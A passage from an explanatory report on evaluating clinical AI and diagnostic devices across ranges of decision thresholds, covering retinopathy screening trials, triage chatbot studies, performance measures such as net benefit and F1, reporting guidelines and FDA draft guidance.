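The two conditions that Hoessly proved mean that a device is useful at thresholds between 1 minus its negative predictive value (NPV) and its positive predictive value (PPV). People with thresholds in that range should follow the result. Anyone with a lower threshold should have the intervention even after a negative result, and anyone with a higher one should decline it even after a positive result.

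Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. It flags 87 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its positive predictive value is 87/177, or 49%. Of the 823 patients it does not flag, 13 (1.6%) have the disease. The device is therefore useful at thresholds from 1.6% to 49%. This range is very different at other prevalences.

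| Prevalence | Useful thresholds | Corresponding cost ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% to 8% | 685 to 11 |
| 5% | 0.75% to 31% | 132 to 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.6% to 49% | 62 to 1.0 |
| 30% | 5.8% to 79% | 16 to 0.3 |

A doctor with a threshold of 10% should use the device where the prevalence is 10%, but would do better to treat no one where it is 1%. In every row, the highest useful cost ratio is about 60 times the lowest. This figure is the diagnostic odds ratio, (0.87/0.13) × (0.90/0.10), which depends only on sensitivity and specificity. If those stay the same, a change in prevalence moves the range up or down but does not change the ratio between its highest and lowest values.

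A device can be useful to someone even if its cut-off is not the best one for them. Suppose the same software could also run at a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. At 10% prevalence, it would find eight more cases per 1,000 patients and flag 135 more healthy people, about 17 for each extra case. Anyone with a threshold below 5.6% would prefer this setting. For someone with a threshold of 2%, the original cut-off is better than treating everyone by the equivalent of 3.5 cases per 1,000 patients, and the more sensitive cut-off is better by 8.8. The original cut-off is useful to this person, but it provides less than half the gain the software could offer. An evaluator who sees only the device's positive and negative results cannot discover this.

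### Autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy

IDx-DR uses retinal photographs taken in a primary care office to report whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no doctor needs to read the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. Its manufacturer has renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

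*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Expert readers graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621. The positive predictive value was therefore 173/238, or 73%, and 25 of the 581 people with negative results (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy.

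The range of 4.3% to 73% applies to the trial's participants, and the disease is probably less common in most clinics. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, and they added 319 people this way. Among the other 500 participants, 97 (19%) had the disease. The researchers corrected the specificity for this recruitment but not the sensitivity, which may be slightly higher than it would be in an ordinary clinic.

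For comparison, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a newer device, AEYE-DS. The team includes staff of the manufacturer. In the first trial, prevalence was 12.3%, sensitivity 93% and specificity 91%. The table applies IDx-DR's published sensitivity and corrected specificity to the lower prevalences.

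| Device and population | Prevalence | Useful thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, all trial participants | 24% | 4.3% to 73% |
| IDx-DR, without the targeted recruitment | 19% | 3.3% to 69% |
| IDx-DR, at the prevalence in the first AEYE-DS trial | 12.3% | 1.9% to 57% |
| AEYE-DS, first trial | 12.3% | 1.1% to 60% |

AEYE-DS has the wider range at the same prevalence, but the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap and the trials enrolled different people. The limits of each range are also uncertain. Using the lower confidence limits for PPV and NPV narrows the AEYE-DS range to about 3–50%.

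The intervention is referral to an eye specialist. At a prevalence of 12.3%, IDx-DR helps anyone whose limit is between two and 50 referrals to find one case. That probably includes most doctors and patients, so the device's single operating point does well across a range of thresholds.

Guidelines, however, recommend regular eye examinations for everyone with diabetes, which amounts to treating all. Someone who agrees with the guidelines might have a threshold below the useful range. But as Abràmoff and colleagues note, fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule, so the realistic alternative to IDx-DR is a recommendation that many patients don't follow. If half of all patients attended regardless of their risk, specialists would see half of the cases. With IDx-DR, they would see more if at least 57% of the people it flagged went to a specialist.

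The useful range also gives every missed case equal weight, whatever its severity. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so one of the 581 people with a negative result (0.2%) had disease visible in photographs. Including cases found by retinal scans raises the number missed to four. A patient who worries mainly about going blind could reasonably rely on a negative result even with a threshold below 1.9%. The device gave no result for another 33 people because their images were too poor. Ten had retinopathy, so anyone with a threshold below 30% should refer such patients too.

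### Chatbots and other systems that give advice without a risk

Symptom checkers and chatbots tell people how urgently to seek care, usually without giving a probability. An evaluator can count advice to seek care as a positive result and calculate a useful range as before.

There is little evidence from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four eligible studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules. The tools directed between 2% and 17.2% of people to less urgent care than they needed (under-triage), and between 8% and 29% to more urgent care than they needed (over-triage). The studies used different definitions, so these figures are not directly comparable.

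In a Dutch study from the review, an app advised people whether to call a doctor, and its advice matched a telephone nurse's for 102 of 126 users. The reported errors imply that the nurse recommended a call for 74 of the 84 users whom the app told to call, and for 14 of the 42 whom it did not. The useful range of thresholds is therefore 33% to 88%. Someone willing to call at a 25% chance that a nurse would recommend it should call whatever the app advises, because the chance is at least 33% either way. The lower limit is so high partly because the nurse recommended a call for 70% of these users. None of the 14 users the app missed had life-threatening symptoms. The nurse's advice is only a stand-in for what happened to the patient.

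The useful range also puts limits on the threshold implied by a system's advice. If a system judged every risk correctly and applied one threshold, everyone it told to seek care would be above that threshold and everyone else would be below it. The threshold would then have to lie between 1 − NPV and the PPV. A more precise estimate requires cases with a known risk, as in the vignette studies of doctors:

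1. Collect real cases and estimate each patient's risk of needing emergency care from the outcomes of similar patients.
2. Submit each case to the chatbot many times, worded as a patient would word it, and record how often the reply urges emergency care.
3. Fit a curve to these shares and find the risk at which half of the replies urge it.

Suppose a chatbot urges emergency care in 10% of replies when the patient's risk is 1%, in 50% when it is 3%, and in 90% when it is 10%. Its implied threshold is the halfway point, 3%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 32. Evaluators could check whether this threshold falls within the range that patients and doctors hold. If the chatbot's advice barely changed with risk, as with statin prescriptions at Stanford, the halfway point would mean little. Chatbots are easier to study this way than doctors, because an evaluator can repeat a case hundreds of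 times and change one detail at a time.

No published study seems to have evaluated a clinical AI with a single operating point across decision thresholds, but one provides some of the material needed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 vignettes and assigned each one or two acceptable levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses.

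Among the clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Among the clear non-urgent cases, it recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 (65%), mostly a scheduled doctor's visit. In borderline cases where the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time.

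If doctors consider those borderline cases close to their own threshold, ChatGPT Health had a higher threshold for emergency care than they did. It seems to have had a lower one for an ordinary doctor's visit. Each decision has its own cost ratio, so an evaluator should estimate a threshold for each. Averaging the two would hide errors in opposite directions.

The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the 128 responses under-triaged the patient. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This looks more like an underestimate of the risk than a high tolerance for missed emergencies. A chatbot's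 or doctor's advice alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Asking a chatbot for its confidence is unlikely to help evaluators test other decision thresholds. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A stated probability that the patient needs emergency care would be more useful, provided evaluators first checked its calibration.

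The implied threshold may also depend on how the evaluator asks. When a relative or friend in the vignette played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% otherwise. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose a single letter. It reran all 60 vignettes on six models in four formats. Patients' messages with free-text answers gave slightly worse results than the original format, while patients' messages with a forced choice gave better results than either. Evaluators should therefore test the format that patients will use.

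Two other 2026 studies compared chatbots on prepared questions that each had an agreed level of urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory problems, with 150 responses per chatbot. *Large language models for late-life depression* has 90 responses per chatbot.

| Subject and chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
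|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Respiratory, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Respiratory, Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression, ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression, Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression, Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

Within each study, the chatbot with the least under-triage also had the least over-triage, so it was the better choice at any cost ratio, provided all errors of the same kind count equally. The chatbots' own cost ratios cannot be calculated from these totals, because they depend on how many extra people a chatbot would have to send for care to catch one more urgent case.

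Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. Sending everyone to the emergency department would have been right only half the time but missed no emergencies, and people with low enough thresholds for seeking emergency care would prefer it. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the British National Health Service's online symptom checker. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies and the symptom checker missed one, but both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection that the symptom checker classified correctly. With so few cases, this comparison gives little evidence about which is better at any threshold.

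### Reasons to keep a single cut-off

If all of a device's users share a threshold, testing it at that threshold is enough. This is nearly the case in a screening programme that invites everyone above a fixed risk. In other settings, a claim that users share a threshold needs evidence, because the thresholds doctors state may differ from the ones they act on, as in the Cleveland study of blood clots. Reporting the range of thresholds over which the device is useful requires no extra data, and it shows whether the device would still be worth using if the programme changed its threshold.

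A positive-or-negative result is poorly suited to allocating limited appointments, even though limited capacity can also seem to call for a single cut-off. A clinic that can see only 100 of every 1,000 patients should see the 100 at highest risk, and its doctors' thresholds matter only if some of those patients fall below them. At 10% prevalence, the illustrative device flags 177 patients per 1,000 without ranking them. Choosing 100 of them at random would find about 49 cases. If the device showed its scores, and these followed bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients, the 100 patients with the highest scores would include about 71 cases.

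When a clinic can't see every patient, the risk of the lowest-risk patient it does see acts as the threshold, which changes whenever the clinic gains or loses staff. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, warns that a cut-off chosen during development may stop being appropriate after deployment because prevalence and capacity vary. An evaluator can allow for this by testing the device at several plausible levels of capacity.

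A device that acts without a doctor has to turn every score into an action, so it needs a cut-off for each patient, but the cut-off can differ between patients. Software could offer several tested settings, and the clinic or patient could choose one before the test. The manufacturer would then need evidence for each setting, and staff might select the wrong one. The extra settings may not be worth adding to a device with a useful range as wide as that of IDx-DR.

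Fixing the cut-off in advance also stops a manufacturer from choosing the most flattering one after seeing the results. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results and images from the manufacturer until the data were final. This is a strong argument for deciding in advance, but a protocol can fix a range just as well as a point. The trial required both sensitivity and specificity to pass, so testing both did not give the manufacturer a second chance. Requiring a device to beat both default policies throughout a fixed range would work the same way. For a positive-or-negative device, an evaluator would only need to compare it with treating everyone at the bottom of the range and with treating no one at the top.

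### Two cut-offs with human review between them

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single cut-off with two. Its method, SA-ROC (safety-aware receiver operating characteristic), starts with a minimum PPV for ruling disease in and a minimum NPV for ruling it out. It searches local data for the lowest cut-off that meets the first target and the highest that meets the second. The software handles patients above the upper cut-off or below the lower one, and a doctor reviews those in the "gray zone" between them. A hospital can instead set one target and a limit on the number of reviews, and the method finds the best achievable value for the other target.

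The researchers applied it to two FDA-cleared systems for detecting breast cancer, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first system had the higher AUC (0.928 against 0.882), and its gray zone shrank faster when the targets were below 95%. With both targets at 100%, the second system ruled out cancer in 290 women without missing a case, compared with 167 for the first, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). Which system is better therefore depends on how strongly a hospital wants to avoid missed cancers, much as it does when two decision curves cross.

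A target of 100% treats a missed cancer as infinitely worse than an unnecessary review. The lower cut-off is just below the lowest score among the 400 cancers, so one unusual or mislabelled mammogram could change it substantially. A new cancer from the same population has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs based on so few extreme scores may be unstable.

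PPV and NPV targets also have the weakness that they apply to the average risk in a zone, while a doctor's threshold applies to each patient's risk. A doctor with a threshold of 6% might set an NPV target of 94%. In the earlier invented example, the 400 patients with a risk of 3% and the 400 with a risk of 9% together have a disease rate of exactly 6%, which meets the target. SA-ROC would therefore rule out all 800, including the 400 whose 9% risk is above the doctor's threshold.

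The method's other mode avoids this. The hospital assigns a value to each of five outcomes (true positive, false positive, true negative, false negative and human review), and the software finds the two cut-offs with the highest total value. These resemble Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, with a doctor's review in place of a further test. A hospital could repeat the search over its range of cost ratios to see how far the cut-offs move.

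The cut-offs also need local data. If 95% of the women in the rule-in zone have cancer when the prevalence is 40%, only about 22% would have it at a prevalence of 1%, assuming the scores of women with and without cancer stay the same. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% but call for tests on larger datasets from several centres and for studies of how doctors use the zones.

### A threshold for deploying the software

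When software helps at some sites and does harm at others, a hospital must first decide whether to switch it on. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, calculates how likely the software must be to help at a site to justify doing so. If the average benefit is B where the software helps, the average harm is H where it does not, and costs are negligible, the threshold is given by the familiar formula H/(H + B). Here it applies to the probability that the software helps at the site, not to a patient's risk.

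Mikkelsen's example is a mathematical correction to AI systems that search patient records. It improved the ranking of search results in six of 13 versions of such a system and worsened it in seven. The average gain and loss were almost equal (0.0757 and 0.0766 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the threshold was 0.50. This assumes that an improvement in ranking does as much good as an equal deterioration does harm. If the improvement is worth a quarter as much, the threshold rises to 0.80, and if it is worth four times as much, it falls to 0.20. Changing a technical setting of the correction also moved the threshold, from 0.32 to 0.70.

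None of the 55 systems Mikkelsen reviewed had been tested with the correction, so published studies could not show whether a site met any of these thresholds. A hospital can test the correction on its own records and switch it on only if the search results improve. With tests under six different conditions, this approach is worthwhile even if the initial chance of benefit is only 7%. The tests must be large enough, because about two-thirds of the harmful cases looked beneficial with a sample of 10 documents, compared with less than 3% with 75.

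The study measured search rankings, not patients' health, so it doesn't show which value between 0.20 and 0.80 is right for a real hospital. Its results support local testing more strongly than using 0.50 as a general rule.

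## What published studies and reporting standards measure

A hospital that wants to know how a model performs over the hospital's own range of thresholds usually has to start from published studies of that model. To find out which measures researchers report, Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health).

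### Measures reported at machine learning conferences

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to identify from the text of each paper whether it tested a binary classifier (a model that sorts cases into two groups) and which measures it used. Among papers with a binary classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, appeared in 27.7% of these papers at CHIL, 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT. Proper scores such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

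Flores and colleagues compare these shares with the decisions each measure suits. AUC suits a clinic that will treat a limited number of patients but doesn't yet know how many. Accuracy suits decisions about each patient separately when the threshold is known to be 50%. The Brier score or log loss, preferably limited to plausible thresholds, suits separate decisions when the threshold is uncertain. Flores and colleagues consider this last situation the most common in practice, yet researchers report the measures suited to it least often.

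The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, because a language model can easily find those terms in a paper. The pattern held when a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rechecked the papers in which Haiku had found a binary classifier, but this check could not recover papers Haiku had missed. The researchers themselves checked only "a handful" of the papers.

The figures for proper scores are less reliable. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but neither was on the list of names allowed in its final summary, which the researchers used for their results. Haiku may have recorded a Brier score as a mean squared error or left it out. Log loss was on the list as cross-entropy, but many papers mention it only as the loss used in training. The instructions also covered decision curves, which the headline results leave out.

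The claim about the most common situation also has limited support. The researchers used Sonnet to classify each paper's decisions as separate or competing for a fixed number of places. The results suggested that nearly all were separate, but the researchers left them out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

### Thirty-two measures and two tests

Medical statisticians Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) assess 32 measures and propose a clearer standard in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Their Viewpoint in The Lancet Digital Health is the final version of their 2024 preprint on the ovarian cancer model ADNEX.

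A performance measure can be judged by two tests. First, it must be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot be expected to score better than the true ones. Sensitivity fails this test because a model that exaggerates every patient's risk can have a higher sensitivity than one that gives the true risks. Second, it must have a clear purpose. It can describe statistical performance alone or judge decisions, but if it judges decisions, it must account properly for the costs of errors.

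Seventeen measures meet both criteria: AUC, six measures of calibration, seven measures of overall performance such as the Brier score, and three measures of clinical utility, including net benefit. Fourteen meet only one. Twelve of these are improper, including accuracy, the Youden index, sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. The other two are the area under the precision-recall curve and the partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve. Van Calster and colleagues object that these two include costs only implicitly.

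Only the F1 score fails both tests. It is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula omits true negatives, so correctly sparing a healthy patient an operation earns no credit. F1 also implies its own threshold, because removing a group of flagged patients raises F1 whenever the group's risk is below half the current score. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82, so F1 would improve if surgeons stopped flagging a group of women with a 30% risk of cancer, even though a surgeon with a 10% threshold would want to operate on them. The score also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the aim were to find benign tumours, the same results would give an F1 of 0.76.

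Recalibrating ADNEX on the 894 women used to test it made its predicted risks more accurate but lowered its F1 and classification accuracy.

| Measure | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The published rates imply that, at the 10% threshold, the recalibrated model found 13 more cancers and flagged 105 more women with benign tumours, about eight for each extra cancer. A surgeon using that threshold would accept up to nine, so net benefit rose very slightly. A researcher who relied on accuracy or F1 would have rejected the recalibration.

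Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. Across this range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving every woman advanced surgery or giving every woman conservative surgery. At 10%, its advantage in net benefit over advanced surgery for everyone is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women. This result applies to women already scheduled for surgery, 49% of whom had cancer. Doctors elsewhere can also use ADNEX to decide whom to refer to a cancer centre, but that use would need to be tested separately, with a range of thresholds and a population suited to the referral decision.

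Van Calster and colleagues call four items essential to report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the disease.

They also recommend that the decision curve cover a range of reasonable thresholds. Several of them have long promoted decision curves, and Vickers co-invented the method, so the recommendation is not an independent endorsement. But their two tests are explicit, so readers who reject the conclusion can say which test they dispute.

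Some researchers who also want evaluation over a range of thresholds disagree about which measures to use. Cabitza and colleagues would select models by average net benefit or by a "local" AUC within clinically meaningful thresholds. The local AUC seems close to the partial AUC that the Viewpoint advises against. A partial AUC usually starts from a requirement such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the risk threshold that meets this requirement can vary widely with specificity and prevalence, so a minimum sensitivity doesn't represent any fixed weighting of missed cases against false positives.

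### What the reporting guidelines ask for

The main checklist for papers on prediction models is less demanding than the Viewpoint. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report, divided into 52 parts. Under one part, authors should specify and justify the measures and plots they used, "(eg, discrimination, calibration, clinical utility)". Clinical utility is thus an example of what they might have measured. The checklist does not mention decision curves, although the glossary gives them as an example of how to assess clinical utility.

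Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Researchers who calculated only an AUC can therefore comply by reporting it fully and explaining why they chose it.

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should give the rationale for any classification "and how the thresholds were identified". This requirement applies only to papers that develop a model, and it concerns the cut-offs that turn risks into categories. Authors could satisfy it by writing that they maximised the Youden index. Other items are more useful for planning an evaluation over a range of thresholds. Authors should describe the model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users, and they can name the decision there. They should also explain any method used to correct class imbalance and any recalibration afterwards.

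TRIPOD+AI's advice on uncertainty conflicts with the Viewpoint's. TRIPOD+AI asks for "model performance estimates with confidence intervals", but the Viewpoint makes an exception for clinical utility, where the value of such intervals is disputed. Collins, Moons, Van Calster and others helped write both documents.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies rather than reporting them. It has 34 questions for reviewers, editors, regulators and others. One asks whether researchers evaluated a model's performance appropriately, and gives "calibration, discrimination, and net benefit" as examples. This puts more pressure on authors to report net benefit than TRIPOD+AI does, because a reviewer can mark a study down for omitting it. However, answering "no" to this question does not automatically lead to a rating of high risk of bias.

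None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI covers whether the range of thresholds was justified, because the tool defines bias as systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. A researcher can estimate net benefit at a threshold of 90% without bias, even if no patient has that threshold. PROBAST+AI does cover some causes of misleading decision curves. Its questions include whether developers who corrected for class imbalance recalibrated the model, and whether evaluators used data without such a correction.

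Collins and colleagues also list guidelines for other kinds of research: CLAIM for medical imaging, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation, CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and CHEERS-AI for cost-effectiveness studies. STARD-AI, which was still in preparation when they wrote, covers diagnostic accuracy and is the natural choice for a device that gives only a positive or negative result.

Stricter journal standards would not necessarily lead more studies to report net benefit at relevant thresholds. Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to reject more papers, but their proposed minimum is external validation, robustness tests, and reporting of calibration and uncertainty. That minimum excludes net benefit, even though they complain in the same editorial that researchers rarely report it at relevant thresholds.

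### The quality of published decision curves

According to Vickers and colleagues, decision curves were common in the medical literature by 2019 but were widely misunderstood. Their use varies between fields. *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a systematic review, describes their adoption as still low.

*The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy* reviews 29 studies of models for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Of these studies, 20 reported calibration and 16 drew a decision curve. Only ten tested the model in several groups of patients, measured calibration numerically and clearly stated the range of thresholds. A clearly stated range may still be unsuitable. One study used 5% to 95%, although the review considers 10% to 50% reasonable for changing a patient's medication. At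 a threshold of 95%, an unnecessary change of drug counts as 19 times as bad as a missed one.

Individual papers show how such problems arise, though not how common they are. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* plots its decision curve for thresholds from 0 to 100% and takes its threshold range from that curve. The curve weights false positives according to the threshold, but the study sets its cut-off with the Youden index, which ignores that weighting.

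Other papers do not make clear what the model is for. *A multicenter, clinically interpretable prediction model for malignancy risk*, a study of thyroid nodules, reports higher net benefit than both default policies across "clinically relevant threshold probabilities". Its description of the decision curve does not give the range of these thresholds or name an intervention. A doctor might use the risk to decide on another scan, a needle biopsy or surgery, and few people would use the same threshold for all three.

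Poor calibration and an artificial prevalence can make the whole decision curve unreliable. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reports that a model based on blood measurements beat both treating every patient and treating none at thresholds from 10% to 60%. The researchers had selected patients with and without sepsis separately, so 33.8% of the sample had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% of patients in a real emergency department. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 10% would by itself move the useful range to about 2% to 25%.

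The model's calibration slope was −0.06, whereas the ideal is 1. A slope near zero suggests that patients with higher predicted risks were hardly more likely to have sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit over such a wide range of thresholds. A few extreme predictions might explain the discrepancy. The paper acknowledges that its design inflates net benefit and calls for a new analysis in a realistic group of patients, but the graph would still mislead a reader who saw nothing else.

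### Why adding a decision curve is not enough

A graph that covers every threshold will nearly always show some benefit. If a model is calibrated and ranks patients better than chance, it beats both default policies at thresholds close to the prevalence, where neither default has any net benefit. Finding such a region is therefore weak evidence that the model would help the people who might use it. A model that is useful at thresholds from 15% to 85% is the best option over most of the graph, but it doesn't help a man who would want a biopsy at a 10% risk.

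A full-width graph also makes important differences too small to see. With a prevalence of 10%, treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.80 at a threshold of 50%. On a vertical axis long enough to show that value, nobody could see the gap of 0.0044 between the two invented models at a threshold of 5%, although it is equivalent to avoiding eight unnecessary interventions per 100 patients.

An evaluation over relevant thresholds must allow for a result that would count against the model. To do this, researchers need to name the intervention, justify the range of thresholds before the analysis, and compare the model with what doctors would otherwise do. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, an audit of models for cardiovascular disease, comes close to this standard. It records an evidence gap unless a study assesses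 net benefit "at clinically relevant thresholds", and it does not count a web calculator as a substitute.

Researchers can still plot a wide range of thresholds if they say which part matters. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but specified in advance that only those from 5% to 30% would be interpreted. The intervention is sending a cell sample for expert review or taking tissue to confirm the diagnosis. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and 2.3 times as bad at 30%. The model did better than both intervening for every patient and intervening for none over most, but not all, of the 5% to 30% range.

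Readers cannot redraw a printed graph for another hospital's prevalence or after recalibration. Van Calster and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their code and the predicted risk and outcome for each of the 894 women. Anyone who disagrees with their threshold range of 5% to 40% can calculate net benefit over a different one.

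## How regulators evaluate clinical AI, and what a test over a range would require

Regulators can keep a device off the market, whereas reporting guidelines are only advice to researchers. Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect manufacturers to weigh a device's benefits against its risks, but largely let them decide how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention, and how much to account for disagreement about that comparison.

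### FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a nonbinding draft guidance for companies that want to sell AI devices in the United States. An appendix on performance testing lists possible measures for each kind of output.

| What the device reports | Measures FDA lists |
|---|---|
| A positive or negative result | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios |
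| One of several risk groups | Risk before and after the test, likelihood ratios |
| A continuous score for the risk of disease | Calibration plot, ROC curve, decision curve analysis |
| A continuous measurement | Average error, agreement with a reference method |

Decision curve analysis is thus one option for risk scores. The appendix does not specify which thresholds the curve should cover or what result would be good enough. It also ties the choice of measure to what the device displays, so a company whose model calculates a risk could show doctors only "positive" or "negative" and report sensitivity and specificity alone.

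FDA is more specific about procedure. The company should finish its study protocol and statistical analysis plan before starting the validation study, and should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. The company also sets acceptance criteria in advance, and the whole 95% confidence interval for each main result usually has to meet them. A sensitivity of 80% would fail a 75% criterion if its interval extended down to 74%. The company should also compare the device with a clinician, a validated device, standard care or another comparator on the same patients. These rules would work as well for a range of thresholds as for a single cut-off.

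### FDA's example device

The draft guidance includes a fictitious device that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. In a study of 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease, the device finds 4,200 cases and wrongly flags 3,400 healthy people. The acceptance criteria are a sensitivity of at least 75% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of at least 50%. The device meets both, with a sensitivity of 84% and a PPV of 55%.

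The device is useful at thresholds from 4.6% (1 minus its negative predictive value, or NPV) to 55% (its PPV), which correspond to cost ratios from 21 down to 0.8. A device that only just met the two criteria would be useful from 7.1% to 50% at the same prevalence. The criteria therefore imply a range of thresholds, although the example includes neither the range nor an assessment of whether it suits the patients.

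FDA also suggests explaining the results in plain language. Each true positive comes with 0.8 false positives, compared with 4 in the draft's "worst-case scenario", where every patient counts as positive. These averages don't show the choice a doctor faces between relying on the device and following up everyone. Per 1,000 patients, following up everyone would find 32 more cases than the device but involve 664 more healthy people, or about 21 for each extra case. If the follow-up is an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is painless and safe, some doctors and patients might accept that, and for them following up everyone is the best policy available.

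The example device rejects recordings of poor quality, and FDA warns that such filters can make a device look better by removing difficult cases. The agency recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as an error. If the device had rejected recordings from another 500 patients, 100 of them with the disease, counting them all as errors would raise the lower end of the useful range from 4.6% to 5.1%. The device would then fail a test over a range that starts at 5%.

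The draft also contains an example model card, a short description of a device written for doctors, patients and the public. Its entries include sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, known biases and instructions for local testing. It has no entry for decision thresholds or for a cost ratio used in training. A reader can work out the useful range from the predictive values, but only at the prevalence in the study. For patient subgroups, the example reports sensitivity and PPV but not NPV, so a reader can work out the top of each group's useful range but not the bottom.

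The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

### Patient preferences and generative AI

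FDA's separate guidance on what patients value, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, became final in March 2026 and replaced a 2016 version. It is not binding either, and companies choose whether to submit patient preference information.

FDA recognised in its 2012 guidance on benefits and risks that patients' tolerance for risk varies, according to *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, a training talk by FDA health economist Gebben. Preference studies can help FDA account for that variation when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks.

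One patient preference study concerned home dialysis without a caregiver present, which is riskier but more convenient. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* says the study showed that some patients would accept the risks, and that this informed the decision to extend the dialysis device's approved use to them. FDA did not need all patients to agree. The same reasoning supports testing a diagnostic model at the thresholds of people who disagree about how much risk of disease justifies a biopsy.

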